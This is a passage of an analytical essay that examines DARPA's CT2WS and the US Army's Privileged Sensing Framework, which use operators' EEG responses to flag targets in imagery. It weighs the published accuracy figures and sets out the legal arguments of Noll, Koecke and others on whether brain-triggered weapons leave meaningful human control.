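The release does not give the number of operators. MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) refers to "a participant" who reviewed footage shot earlier at desert and rainforest test sites. If there was only one participant, the 91% shows little about how other soldiers would do, since decoding accuracy varies widely between people.

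The radar patent also describes a live field trial of CT2WS by HRL, in which people on foot and in vehicles moved in front of the camera, some of them trying to stay hidden. They carried GPS recorders so that the researchers could later check where they had been. The trial's 45-minute scenarios included 268 events in total. CT2WS detected 84% of them, compared with 41% for the Cerberus Scout, a commercial system in which radar directs a movable camera.

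| Source | System | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Camera and software | Not given | 810 an hour |
| DARPA | The same, with a person in an EEG cap | 91% | 5 an hour |
| DARPA | The same, with Cerberus Scout radar added | 100% | Not given |
| Radar patent | Cerberus Scout | 41% | No data |
| Radar patent | CT2WS | 84% | No data |
| Radar patent | Panoramic camera, software and radar | 95% | No data |

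It isn't clear whether the 84% and the 91% come from the same tests. DARPA's release says in one place that the system identified "up to 91 percent" of targets, so 91% may have been its best result. The trial also has no false alarm data, so its detection figures are hard to compare.

The 95% in the last row comes from a system that apparently didn't use brain signals, since the account of the test doesn't mention EEG. HRL calculated the figure afterwards from recorded video and radar. In the account, a person examined the radar's detections as they arrived, along with the software's top 50 every 30 seconds, and decided which were real. The result shows that a person could find most of the targets by looking at the clips and choosing. It doesn't show that EEG was useless, because the radar gave this system an advantage over CT2WS.

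The radar system detected 41% of targets in the trial. If it detected the same share of the targets that the camera and operator missed, adding it to a system that detects 91% would raise the total to about 95%, not the reported 100%. To reach 100%, the radar had to detect every target that they missed. That could happen if those targets were hidden from view but visible to radar, or if the test had few targets. MIT Technology Review reports the result as "close to 100 percent".

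### Comparisons with ordinary equipment and a button

DARPA contrasts CT2WS with "current miss rates of 47 percent or greater" for binoculars, cameras and portable radars. It doesn't say who measured those rates, and nothing in the release indicates that they came from the CT2WS tests. MIT Technology Review attributes the number to "some military studies" but reports 47% as the share of dangers that people detect, whereas DARPA's figure implies that soldiers detect at most 53%. Neither figure can serve as a baseline for the 91% unless we know the distance, the terrain and how well the targets were hidden. HRL's claim to have beaten expert binocular users suggests that a direct comparison took place, but the company's announcement doesn't include either side's score.

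DARPA compared software alone with software plus a person wearing an EEG cap, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the EEG from the effect of adding a person. People are good at telling a bird from a man on foot, and might have rejected most of the 810 false alarms without the EEG. A fairer test of the EEG would have kept everything else the same and given the viewers a button instead of a cap.

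When images appear at ten a second, a button press can't reliably show which one prompted it, but the operator doesn't have to watch them that fast. HRL Laboratories found that a person using the threat chip display could check about 50 clips in 30 seconds, and could keep this up for as long as four hours, provided that the clips were well ranked and fewer than a fifth contained targets. At that rate, a person could check an hour's 2,304 images in 23 minutes by clicking alone. By these figures, the EEG would save up to 19 minutes of each hour, less the time spent on calibration, breaks and checking the flagged images. That could matter to a tired sentry who has other duties, but DARPA's figures don't show any gain in accuracy over deliberate review.

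### After the 2012 announcement

No known technical paper describes the test behind DARPA's figures, though the HRL team published work on parts of the system. Khosla, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2011) extended the method from still images to video in *Optimal detection of objects in images and videos using electroencephalography (EEG)*, but their paper appeared in the month that HRL announced the third phase. In *A low-bandwidth graphical user interface for high-speed triage*, Huber, Khosla and colleagues (2013) present the threat chip display as a way for a person to confirm actual threats after software, radar or EEG has listed candidates.

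DARPA said in 2012 that the technology was moving to the Army's Night Vision Lab, as did HRL Laboratories' *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)*. There is no known public evaluation of the system by the Night Vision Lab, or account of what the lab did with it. Army budget documents might show whether the work continued.

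## The view that a decoded response is the operator's own judgment

In HRL's design for CT2WS, the operator clicked on the real targets after the decoder had flagged them, so the final choice was clearly the operator's. Without the click, the only human contribution to the decision would be the brain response. On one view, the decision would still be the operator's, because the operator has already judged that the image contains a target and the decoder only reads that judgment from the brain instead of waiting for a click.

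Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, sets out several arguments for this view before rejecting it. Koecke imagines a remote-controlled vehicle whose machine gun fires when an implant detects the operator's response to a target. The system would be a reactive brain-computer interface, which acts on responses that images evoke rather than on deliberate commands. This weapon is hypothetical, and the tested systems only sorted or flagged images, using scalp electrodes that pick up a weaker signal than an implant.

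### What the operator has been told to find

A decoder that uses only EEG has no information about what is in a picture. In the San Diego test, a decoder calibrated on aeroplanes could still find helipads, because the analysts knew what they were looking for and their brains responded when they saw it. The decoders Li and colleagues tested also carried over from one kind of target to another.

The response therefore seems to involve the viewer's understanding of the task, unlike a reflex such as blinking at a flash. Koecke adds that a soldier's response would draw on knowledge of combat and the law on targeting, and that no object has such knowledge.

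But an instruction can shape the response only to what the viewer can see. In an example Koecke borrows from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a man without a uniform fires a rifle near an army platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats.

### Judging at a glance

People can make good judgments very quickly. Marathe and colleagues note that viewers detect targets accurately at 2 to 10 images a second. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, define a person's autonomy in a field of expertise as the capacity for self-governed action within it. An analyst who has read satellite images for years might exercise that capacity at a glance, without being able to list the features by which they recognized a missile site.

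The harder case is proportionality, the legal duty not to attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Noll (2014) argues in *Weaponising Neurotechnology* that this takes imagination to foresee the losses and reasoning to weigh them against a very different kind of advantage. Noll doubts that anyone can do either unconsciously and fast enough. Koecke replies that soldiers in the heat of combat don't reason in words either, and that the Red Cross commentary on the treaty treats proportionality as mainly a question of common sense and good faith. If the law accepts a soldier's split-second decision, the lack of verbal reasoning alone can't disqualify a brain response.

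Noll objects that seeing something quickly is different from recognising it as a legitimate target, which means checking it against criteria. A soldier who decides fast can still hesitate and look around before firing, whereas the operator of Koecke's imagined weapon could not guide, predict or veto the result.

### Choosing to use the system

The operator puts on the cap knowing what it does and can take it off at any time. Koecke argues that this freedom would keep even the operator of the imagined weapon from becoming a mere instrument, since the operator stays conscious and lends the machine a brain response for a purpose. Lund University's *Neuroweapons place in a future war* quotes Noll comparing the technology to a highly sophisticated telescopic sight, and a soldier who aims through a sight still decides whether to shoot. In the version Noll describes there, however, the computer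 shows the soldier the flagged image again for a deliberate second look.

The choice to use the system means more if operators know how they perform. With enough practice in simulation, they could learn in which conditions their responses are accurate and use the system only then. A soldier might rely on it for vehicles in open desert and switch it off near a village.

Being able to stop the system is different from controlling what it does in a particular case. If a weapon fired as soon as it detected a response, the operator could switch it off after a mistake but could not prevent that mistake.

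### Comparing the response with a later judgment

Koecke describes a test that could support the view. Operators respond to scenes in a simulation while the decoder records its flags. Afterwards, the operators review the same scenes consciously, and researchers compare their answers with the flags. If the two match in "every instance (or most instances)", the operators would rarely or never have wanted to correct a flag. Supporters of the view could then argue that a flag reliably stands in for the operator's decision.

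To make the test fair, researchers would need to calibrate the decoder on other scenes and fix its threshold in advance. During the review, operators should not know which scenes the decoder flagged, because that could influence their answers. They should have as much time as they want and any context a careful soldier would ask for. Researchers should ask them whether they endorse the target, meaning that they agree on reflection that it is a proper one. Asking only whether they can see a rifle would make the test too easy.

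The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure when targets are rare. Take the earlier example of a decoder with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and suppose that operators endorse 400 of the 10,000 scenes as targets:

| | Endorsed on review | Not endorsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 960 | 1,320 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,640 | 8,680 |

The decoder and the operators agree on 9,000 scenes, or 90%, but the operators endorse only 27% of the decoder's flags. A decoder that never flagged anything would agree with them on 96% of scenes. The share of flags that operators endorse and the share of endorsed targets that the decoder flagged are more useful measures than overall agreement. For a weapon, the first matters most, because a flag that the operator would have rejected could kill someone.

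The best benchmark for that figure is how often operators endorse their own deliberate decisions. The same people could run a matching simulation with an ordinary trigger and review those decisions in the same way. Suppose they endorse 97% of their shots. If they also endorsed about 97% of the flags, the flags would match their considered judgment as well as their deliberate shots do. If they endorsed only 80% of the flags, the decoder would be adding errors of its own or acting on first impressions that the operators would have corrected.

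High endorsement rates are hard to reach when few scenes contain targets. If 4% of scenes contain them and the decoder finds 90% of those, operators will endorse 99% of flags only if the false alarm rate is below about 0.04%. At the 0.2% rate that DARPA's figures for CT2WS imply, about one flag in 20 would be wrong.

The test also has to be large. If 1% of a system's flags deserved rejection, there would be only about a 5% chance that operators would reject none of 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 flags without a rejection would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flags without a rejection. The scenes would need to include hard cases such as the farmer with the rifle, because a test full of obvious tanks would show little about how the system handles people.

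No known published study has made this comparison. The available error rates measure how often responses differed from the experimenters' labels. In the Army experiment, according to Koecke, median error rates ranged from 5% to 12% when participants had to pick out people with guns and spare people without them. These rates don't show whether participants would have stood by their responses on reflection.

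An operator can endorse a flag that is wrong. One who wrongly believes that every armed man is a lawful target could endorse every flag on an armed man and get a perfect score. Noll imagines experts in the law of war watching software make targeting decisions in simulations and correcting it where they think it is wrong, although Noll doesn't recommend building such a system. A similar review of neural flags would help with this problem by checking whether the decisions were right as well as whether they were the operator's own.

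The main objection to the test is that agreement shows only that the flags predict what the operator would decide. Image-recognition software trained on the operator's past decisions might also pass, even with the operator absent. Supporters can reply that a correct neural flag, unlike the software's prediction, results from the operator looking at the scene. Koecke, though, holds that no amount of testing beforehand can replace control during an attack.

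### The Army's Privileged Sensing Framework

The US Army Research Laboratory has the most developed engineering version of this idea. Its Privileged Sensing Framework treats human responses as inputs to a joint decision and weights each input by how much it should be trusted at that moment. *The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018) calls this "privileging" information, meaning that each person or program gets special rights that depend on its characteristics, the task and the goals.

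The laboratory's own account, *New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017), explains the motive. Designers often rely on people to step in when automation fails, but people get tired, lose concentration and make mistakes, even when they are skilled. Marathe and colleagues also criticise systems that keep a human as the ultimate decision authority, because constant monitoring overloads soldiers and makes poor use of the strengths of both people and machines.

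In *Taming the Torrent*, Perconti and Morris (2016) show how the framework could work for target recognition. An expert, a novice and three image-recognition programs each score a rapid stream of images. The system estimates each contributor's state and combines the scores into one decision. The expert and novice respond by pressing a button, but Marathe and colleagues have combined image-recognition software with both button presses and EEG.

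A weighted average shows the principle. In an invented example, the operator's brain response and the software each give an image a score from 0 to 1, and w is the operator's weight:

combined score = w × operator's score + (1 − w) × software's score

The system flags any image that scores above 0.5.

| Operator's condition | w | Operator's score | Software's score | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
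| Alert | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65 | flagged |
| Tired | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 | passed over |

The operator's response is the same in both rows. The result changes only because the system trusts a tired operator less.

Marathe and colleagues combine their sources with a more elaborate rule. The rule can count each source as partly "undecided", to a degree that depends on the source's past record. An unreliable source therefore has less influence, but the system doesn't treat its uncertainty as evidence that the target is absent.

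Choosing the right weight is difficult. In one Army test, 17 people looked for objects such as chairs in pictures of a cluttered office. Marathe and colleagues compared each person's hit rate with the strength of their alpha waves, a brain rhythm often linked to attention, over a sliding three-minute window. The link was stronger in some people than in others, so one rule for turning brain activity into a weight may not suit everyone.

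The decoder's confidence in a single response can also mislead. When the Army experiment included people who were not targets, the decoder misclassified them at a high rate even when its confidence was high. Weighting responses by confidence would then give more influence to some of the most dangerous mistakes.

The evidence for the framework itself comes mainly from simulations, in which it improved both accuracy and speed. *The Privileged Sensing Framework* presents these as a proof of concept. The laboratory says later studies extended the approach to driving, target detection, and command and control.

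### Whether a weighted source can have authority

The laboratory describes the human's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says that the framework preserves the human as "a primary, critical and central authority", but it also describes the human as "a special class of sensor" and no longer as the person whose decision is always final.

In the invented example, both descriptions can be true, but not at the same time. While the operator's weight is above one half, a score of 0 from the operator always blocks a flag and a score of 1 always produces one. When the system rates the operator as unreliable and the weight falls below one half, the software's score can override the operator's, and the operator may not know this has happened. For example, if w is 0.3, the operator scores an image at 0 and the software scores it at 1, the total is 0.7 and the system flags an image that the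 operator's response clearly ruled out.

Letting software set the weights might still reduce mistakes. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. But a more accurate joint decision isn't necessarily the operator's decision. Even when a court believes one witness above all others, the judge still decides the case. In a weighted system, much of the judge's role passes to whoever sets the weights and the threshold.

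The operator could keep authority if the system required the operator's agreement before acting. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) points out that a system can leave a person in charge of an action while a machine carries it out. Perconti and Morris include "consequence-based privilege functions", which adjust the balance between operator and machine according to risk. A designer could use them to require explicit human approval before a strike while leaving the sorting of images to the weighted score. The authority would then come from the approval, however much weight the brain response had.

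Researchers haven't settled whether the human or the machine should make the final decision. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (2025) describes a method that accepts whichever of their answers comes with more confidence, but calls the final choice between them an open problem.

Some of the Army's longer-term ideas give the person less say. AFCEA, a defence communications association, reports an example from the Army researcher Jean Vettel in which an AI system uses a soldier's stress to help work out that a terrorist is in a nearby building. The system then locks the doors, as a human teammate might have done, without the soldier making that decision.

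Warrior Maven's *Army AI Uses Human Brain as a Combat Sensor* describes a proposed future system that would pool the responses of a group of soldiers who see the same thing, possibly to send a drone, call for air support or direct fire at a target. If ten soldiers had equal weight, each would contribute a tenth of the score, and a soldier whose brain showed no response to the target could not prevent the strike if the other nine responded strongly.

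## The view that the operator has become a sensor

When ten soldiers' brain responses are combined into one score and none of them can stop the strike, each soldier supplies information and somebody or something else decides. Noll and Koecke, who write on the law of war, argue that a lone operator would be in much the same position if an evoked brain response triggered a weapon. The operator would see the target and the weapon would attack it without anyone having decided to attack. Their arguments apply to the tested systems only where those systems share this imagined weapon's features.

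### The rules a weapon has to satisfy

Two principles of international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how wars may be fought, govern the choice of targets. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only the military ones. Telling them apart can be hard even with plenty of time to look. A person with a gun may be a regular soldier, a member of an irregular force, a civilian who has lost protection by joining the fighting, or a civilian who is still protected.

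Proportionality, the ban on excessive civilian harm, applies once the attacker has found a lawful target. An ammunition lorry is a lawful target, but if it stands beside a crowded clinic, the attacker has to weigh the likely deaths there against the value of destroying the lorry.

States also have to check that new weapons are lawful before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that studies, develops or acquires one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that also apply in peacetime.

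Noll reports that only nine of 158 parties to the protocol had set up formal review procedures, and that states usually keep the contents of their reviews secret. The United States, which funded most of the systems tested so far, has never ratified the protocol, although its Army has had its own regulation on legal reviews of weapons since at least 1979. Koecke says the duty to review arguably binds every state as customary law.

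Lawyers also disagree about whether a review should consider proportionality, because what is proportionate depends so much on the particular attack. Koecke follows the Red Cross's guide to these reviews, under which reviewers consider whether a weapon's characteristics and foreseeable effects allow people to use it proportionately.

### Seeing a target and recognising one

Noll calls a weapon system a "neuroweapon" if it uses brain activity and attacks before any conscious thought about the target. Noll is less troubled by devices such as DARPA's planned threat-detecting binoculars, whose users can still be aware of what they gain and lose.

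The argument builds on three imagined cases. In a street battle, a soldier sees a figure and has to work out whether it is an ally, an enemy or a civilian. On a military jet, a sensor detects ultraviolet light from an incoming missile and a computer releases decoys at once. Nobody has to work out the missile's legal status, so detecting it is enough. In the third case, a drone operator wears an EEG cap, and a computer opens fire when it detects the right brain signal. The figure on the operator's screen may be a civilian, so the operator faces the same problem as the soldier, but the system acts on detection alone, as the jet's computer does.

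Noll's doubts about unconscious judgment belong to a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An attacker has to check a target against legal criteria as well as see it.
2. Proportionality also takes imagination and reason, because no common unit can measure future civilian losses against a military advantage.
3. A neuroweapon is fast because it acts before the operator has thought consciously about the target.
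4. It is hard to see how anyone could do all this unconsciously and at that speed.
5. The operator therefore can't apply the law, and a superior has to review every target before the weapon fires.
6. That review uses up the time that the weapon was supposed to save.

If all six steps hold, armed forces can use a neuroweapon lawfully only by giving up the reason for having one.

The last step holds for a weapon that is meant to shoot first. In the Army experiment, people pressed a button about half a second after a target appeared. A gun that fired on a brain response at 300 milliseconds would fire about a fifth of a second before the button press, which is too short a time for a second person to look at the scene and think about it. Searching satellite images is different, because most of the time saved comes from not having to inspect most of the picture. The earlier estimate based on Honeywell's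 speeds suggests that a careful review of the hotspots would preserve much of that saving.

Noll also doubts that reviewers would be willing to overrule the system. He thinks they would tend to treat a brain signal as an objective reading of nature, and would know that every moment of thought slowed the weapon down. He offers no experiment to support this prediction. He adds that the reviewer would be the real operator, as the only person who considers the target, and asks whether a superior would then have to review the reviewer's decision. That worry seems weaker, because soldiers often decide to shoot without anyone checking first, and if the reviewer makes a proper decision, the law doesn't obviously require another one.

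### Whether the law has to be put into words

Part of Noll's case depends on a disputed view of the mind. He accepts that if perception and thought are simply signals in the brain, a weapon that uses those signals would be compatible with the law. He doubts that they are, and draws on research suggesting that thinking depends on the whole body. But the six steps don't depend on his view of the mind. Even if every thought is brain activity, the response that a decoder picks up within a second of an image appearing is only a small part of that activity. Imagining what a strike would do to the people in a nearby house would take further brain activity that happens later and that the decoder doesn't measure.

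Noll also thinks language matters because nobody can write distinction and proportionality as a computer script, which in his view is why armed forces have legal advisers talk with commanders. He concludes that the more armed forces use neuroweapons, the less they will apply the law.

Koecke replies that soldiers under fire don't put the law into words either. That is a good answer to the strict version of this claim, but it doesn't remove the need to check. A soldier can hesitate, look at what a man is aiming at, notice the dead wolf and hold fire without forming a sentence. The comparison with a brain-triggered weapon depends on whether the soldier has the chance to do this.

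Talking about a target matters more when several people share the work. Noll finds the study by Stoica and colleagues, which pooled EEG from several viewers, especially striking. A single viewer at least sees the scene and could think about it, but when signals are pooled, each viewer contributes a fragment, a computer combines the fragments, and no one person has in mind both what the system gains and what it loses. In Noll's view, humanitarian law assumes that the same person perceives and thinks, so it may produce different results when that isn't the case.

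Armies have always divided this work among scouts who report, analysts who interpret and commanders who give the order. But a scout can tell the commander that a man is probably carrying a rifle, though it might be a spade, and the commander can ask how good the view was. An averaged EEG score leaves out the viewers' reasons for doubt, and nobody can question it in this way. A commander who received the score along with the image could still make a decision, but nobody could if the score went straight to a weapon.

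Noll borrows an image for this from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wrote that the river is built into the hydroelectric plant rather than the plant into the river. Noll applies it to legal experts whose recorded decisions would supply the raw material for targeting software. The image fits pooled viewers at least as well, because the system uses only their responses and nothing else they might think.

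### An imagined gun with two triggers

Koecke makes a more technical legal argument by comparing two ways of firing the machine gun on her imagined robot vehicle. Mode A uses an active interface, which responds to a command the operator forms on purpose, and Mode B uses the reactive one.

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | Live view from a 360-degree camera, which the operator can steer | Rapid stream of images of the vehicle's surroundings |
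| What fires the gun | The operator imagines pressing a button with the right hand | The operator's brain responds to a target |
| Chance to hesitate before a shot | Yes | No |
| Freedom to stop using the system | Yes | Yes |
| Koecke's conclusion | Lawful | Unlawful |

She argues that the soldier isn't a weapon, because the soldier is free to stop, but is part of a weapon system, which the legal scholar Michael Schmitt defines as including the personnel and equipment a weapon needs to work. An enemy who captures a rifle can fire it, but an enemy who captures the robot vehicle can't use it in the same way without the soldier's brain. The brain serves as the trigger in both modes, and in Mode B it also does the processing that picks out the target. She concludes that the soldier is both a combatant, with a combatant's duties, and part of a means of warfare that Article 36 requires the state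 to review.

The comparison with a captured rifle isn't enough to support this step, because a rifle with a fingerprint lock would also be useless to the enemy, and nobody would call its owner a component of the weapon. The brain's role in processing the images is a better reason, at least for Mode B. A state would probably have to review the gun and its interface whether or not the soldier counts as part of them. This step mainly brings the soldier's brain response into the review, so that lawyers have to ask how far a soldier can control it.

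The soldier's status could also matter after the fighting, because the law protects combatants who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, ask how captors could know whether a prisoner's implant was still sending information or could launch a strike. They suggest that soldiers may need a way to switch such devices off and to show that they have done so. They note that a removable cap creates far fewer problems than an implant.

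### Why good test results are not enough

Koecke also considers meaningful human control, a phrase used in the debate on autonomous weapons for the minimum human oversight required for a decision to use force. The phrase doesn't appear in Additional Protocol I, so a lack of such control doesn't by itself make a weapon unlawful. Koecke uses it as shorthand for whether soldiers can reliably carry out their intention to attack only lawful targets. In Mode B, that depends on whether they have enough control over their own unconscious responses.

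The most permissive standard would require only that the soldier's responses in simulations match the same soldier's later judgments. Koecke rejects this standard because Article 57 of the protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. A state can't meet that continuing duty by testing a weapon once and then neglecting practical precautions in the field.

The article also requires attackers to take every feasible precaution, which means whatever is practically possible in the circumstances. A state might argue that an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than a person would. Koecke argues that a state can't make this argument for Mode B, because the alternative is the same soldier deciding consciously, and she thinks Mode B could at best do equally well. The obvious precaution is therefore to let the soldier decide, unless there is a pressing military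 need for the faster weapon.

There could be exceptions. A vehicle might cross open ground for a moment before driving in among houses, and a faster shot would then put fewer civilians at risk. But such cases must be rare if the weapon saves only a fraction of a second.

The argument from precaution faces a harder problem if tests show that the two modes are equally accurate. Choosing Mode A would then not reduce the expected harm to civilians, and the argument would lose much of its force. Koecke would have to answer that tests can't include every situation a soldier will meet. A soldier who decides consciously can notice something unexpected and stop, but in Mode B the gun has already fired by then.

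### Whether speed could justify the risk

Supporters of fast weapons argue that armies need them to keep up with their enemies. Koecke replies that a ban would bind both sides, so neither would fall behind. Koecke also argues that an army that speeds up the fighting by adopting Mode B can't use that speed to justify adopting it.

Koecke's reply about equal treatment assumes that the enemy obeys the law. She also accepts that computers may determine the speed of combat, so an army without Mode B could face autonomous weapons that react faster than any person. It could respond with its own, if they passed review, but then a gun that has to wait for a human brain would have little purpose. Her point about justification works only against the side that adopted Mode B first, because the other side could fairly say that it hadn't created the problem.

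Mode B may not be faster than an ordinary button. The Army decoder, from one of the studies that Koecke draws on, used one second of EEG for each image, so a gun connected to it would fire nearly half a second later than a gun with a button. A decoder could work with a shorter recording, possibly with some loss of accuracy, and an implant would give it a clearer signal. But the speed that makes Mode B both attractive and dangerous is an assumption about future equipment.

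### The missing veto

Since testing isn't enough, Koecke applies the standard she says most scholars support, that a person must be able to supervise and stop an attack. She takes the details from a comparative study by Jonathan Kwik, who divides this control into three parts.

- **Awareness** means that soldiers understand the mission, the equipment and how their own responses affect it. Training and simulation could provide this.
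- **Weaponeering** means choosing whether the weapon suits the situation. A Mode B operator could do this too.
- **Context control** means adjusting the weapon during the operation and being able to abort an attack. The operator could limit how many targets the gun may shoot in a given period, but couldn't stop an individual shot.

Mode B fails only on that last point. Koecke describes the evoked response as the earliest detectable sign of the soldier's reaction, appearing before the soldier is aware of the target. Because the gun fires as soon as it receives the signal, the soldier has no time to veto the shot. Without a veto, she argues, nobody can predict with reasonable certainty that the weapon's attacks will be lawful, so Mode B breaches distinction and proportionality.

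Mode B would rule out hesitation every time, whereas a rifle leaves room for it. One objection is that ordinary soldiers can't always stop themselves either, since someone who fires in panic may have no real chance to reconsider and can't recall the bullet. Such cases matter less under Article 36, which applies to the weapon more than to any one soldier's conduct.

The veto would be harder to defend as a test for all weapons. Nobody can veto the explosion of an anti-vehicle mine, and international law restricts those mines without banning them outright. Koecke's standard depends on what precautions are practical, and she says she isn't proposing a fixed level of control that every weapon must meet. For Mode B, a practical precaution is easy to find because the person who could make the decision is already there.

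### How far the conclusion reaches

Koecke concludes that Mode B would be unlawful from the start, so a state could not adopt it for any battlefield. This goes further than Article 36 requires, since a review can find that the law would prohibit a weapon in some circumstances and permit it in others. A state might decide that Mode B was acceptable against warships far from any civilian vessel but not in a town. Koecke accepts that operators can choose when to use the system, so they could follow such a rule.

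Koecke acknowledges that some lawyers would say precautions and military necessity matter only when judging a particular attack. On that view, a state could develop and buy Mode B, but would have to take constant care whenever it used the weapon. She calls her own reading far-reaching and defends it as erring on the side of caution. Her analysis covers only armed conflicts between states. She also says the split between active and reactive interfaces is too simple, because researchers are developing hybrids that use both kinds of signal. She accepts that nobody may ever build such a weapon.

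Both authors also assume that the brain signal comes before awareness, which scientists dispute. If viewers are already aware of a target when the signal appears, their contribution would not be unconscious. Much of the legal argument would still hold, though. Noll could say that a viewer can be aware of a man with a rifle without having checked whether he is a lawful target. Koecke could say that awareness doesn't help if the gun fires before the soldier can act on it. The time between the signal and the shot matters most for the veto.

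An engineer can change that time. For example, the gun could show the operator the image again after each detection, wait three seconds, and fire unless the operator cancelled. The image would have to stay on the screen, because an operator watching several pictures a second couldn't tell which one the gun was about to act on. This would no longer be Mode B, which by definition has no delay, so Koecke's conclusion wouldn't automatically apply. It would still be unclear whether three seconds is long enough for a real decision.

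Mode A may deserve more suspicion than Koecke gives it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a conference on military neurotechnology in November 2025. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026) describes active interfaces that work from outside the skull as slow, noisy and inaccurate. An implant would do better, but any decoder will sometimes detect an imagined button press when the operator didn't imagine one. The gun would then fire without anyone having decided to fire it, consciously or unconsciously. Koecke's approval of Mode A therefore depends on false detections being very rare, and a physical button might be safer.

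### Other lawyers on intention and control

Anna Gielas, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, raises a related concern in a 2025 post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog. A decoder between the soldier and the weapon now has to interpret ambiguous brain activity. After an accidental killing, investigators might be unable to tell whether the soldier intended it, the device malfunctioned or the decoder misread the signal. This problem affects both active and reactive interfaces.

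Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, also see serious gaps in the rules on responsibility. According to New Law Journal's *Battle for the brain* (2026), which summarises their article, weapons that fire before conscious thought could separate the criminal act from the guilty mind that criminal law normally requires. Responsibility might then move up to the commanders who deployed the weapons. They argue that the law has to settle which parts of human judgement must remain "irreducibly human".

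Lubell and Al-Khateeb worry more about information travelling in the opposite direction, from an AI system into a soldier's brain. The soldier would formally be in the loop but might only carry out the computer's decision. A system built to speed up reactions gives people little reason or time to question it, and soldiers might struggle to tell the computer's input from their own thoughts. The tested EEG systems don't send anything into the brain, so this danger doesn't arise in the same form. But in CT2WS, software chose many of the images that operators saw, and people can defer to a ranked list on a screen just as they can to an implant.

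Their chapter also shows that Article 36 wouldn't cover every device, such as an interface that only monitored a soldier's health. An interface that helped soldiers perceive threats and choose targets faster might need a weapons review, even if it couldn't fire anything, because its accuracy could influence an attack. On this reasoning, a state might have to review a system like CT2WS if its reports were used in decisions to shoot, although Koecke's argument against Mode B wouldn't make the system unlawful.

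Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) say in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR report, that the legal problems are still theoretical because military use is at a very early stage and much of the research is still in laboratories. They expect the technology to complicate the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where governments already disagree about how much human control is enough. For instance, a rule that required only a human in the loop could let a state claim that Mode B complied because a human brain had triggered every shot.

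Gielas also sees possible benefits for civilians. An interface that monitored stress and fatigue could pass a decision from an overloaded soldier to a calmer one. The brain also produces a measurable response when a person sees a machine make a mistake, and researchers have used it to correct robots. Koecke wants to protect the soldier's chance to reconsider. Using the error response as an automatic veto in Mode B wouldn't provide that chance, because the veto would come from the same kind of involuntary reaction as the signal that fired the gun.

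Gielas reports the view that a complete ban on military brain-computer interfaces would go too far because it could delay medical devices for people with neurological disorders. She points to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned one kind of laser weapon before it was widely used, without restricting other military lasers. States could similarly ban only implants, or only interfaces that control a weapon directly. A ban on direct control would cover both of Koecke's modes, including the one she considers lawful, but analysts could still use their brain signals to sort satellite images.

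## The view that it depends on what the signal is allowed to do

On a third view of the operator's role, whether a person is judging depends on what the P300 brain response is used to do, and on whether someone looks at the image again before anything serious happens, with enough time and information to say no. This view supports a law that would let analysts sort images with their brain signals but stop soldiers from firing weapons with them.

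Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks control over weapons along similar lines:

1. A person thinks the target over before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks a target and a person has to approve it.
4. Software picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software picks a target and attacks it without anyone's involvement.

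Level 1 is the ideal. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) edition of the same text, requires the person to understand the situation around the target at the time of the attack and to have time to consider what the target is, why it matters and what other harm might follow.

This scale covers attacks, but the tested brain-signal systems mostly affect which pictures a person inspects. They need a different list.

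### Four uses of the signal

| Use | Who decides | On what information | Can the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a queue for inspection | The analyst | The full image, with the usual tools | Yes, image by image |
| Discarding unflagged images | Whoever set the threshold, through the software | One brain response to a brief glimpse | No, unless someone goes back through the discards |
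| Confirming a target that software proposed | The decoder, if the brain response counts as the answer | One brain response to a small picture that software chose | Only if the system adds a step, such as a click |
| Triggering an action | The decoder | One brain response to a brief glimpse | No |

Columbia's systems for analysts are the clearest cases of ordering, because the analysts inspected each high-ranking location before deciding what it was. Honeywell's map also covered the whole satellite image, so analysts could have looked anywhere. But in their test, Mathan and colleagues counted a target as missed if no hotspot overlapped it, so they treated everything outside the hotspots as discarded. An analyst working through a ranked queue also discards images if there is only time for the first 500, but at least chooses where to stop.

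Other designs discard images more directly. DARPA's analyst programme planned to put flagged chips in a smaller folder, and CT2WS operators could set a minimum score for their display. The San Diego prototype gave more control to the analyst, who dismissed all 49 chips in a burst by deliberately reporting "no targets".

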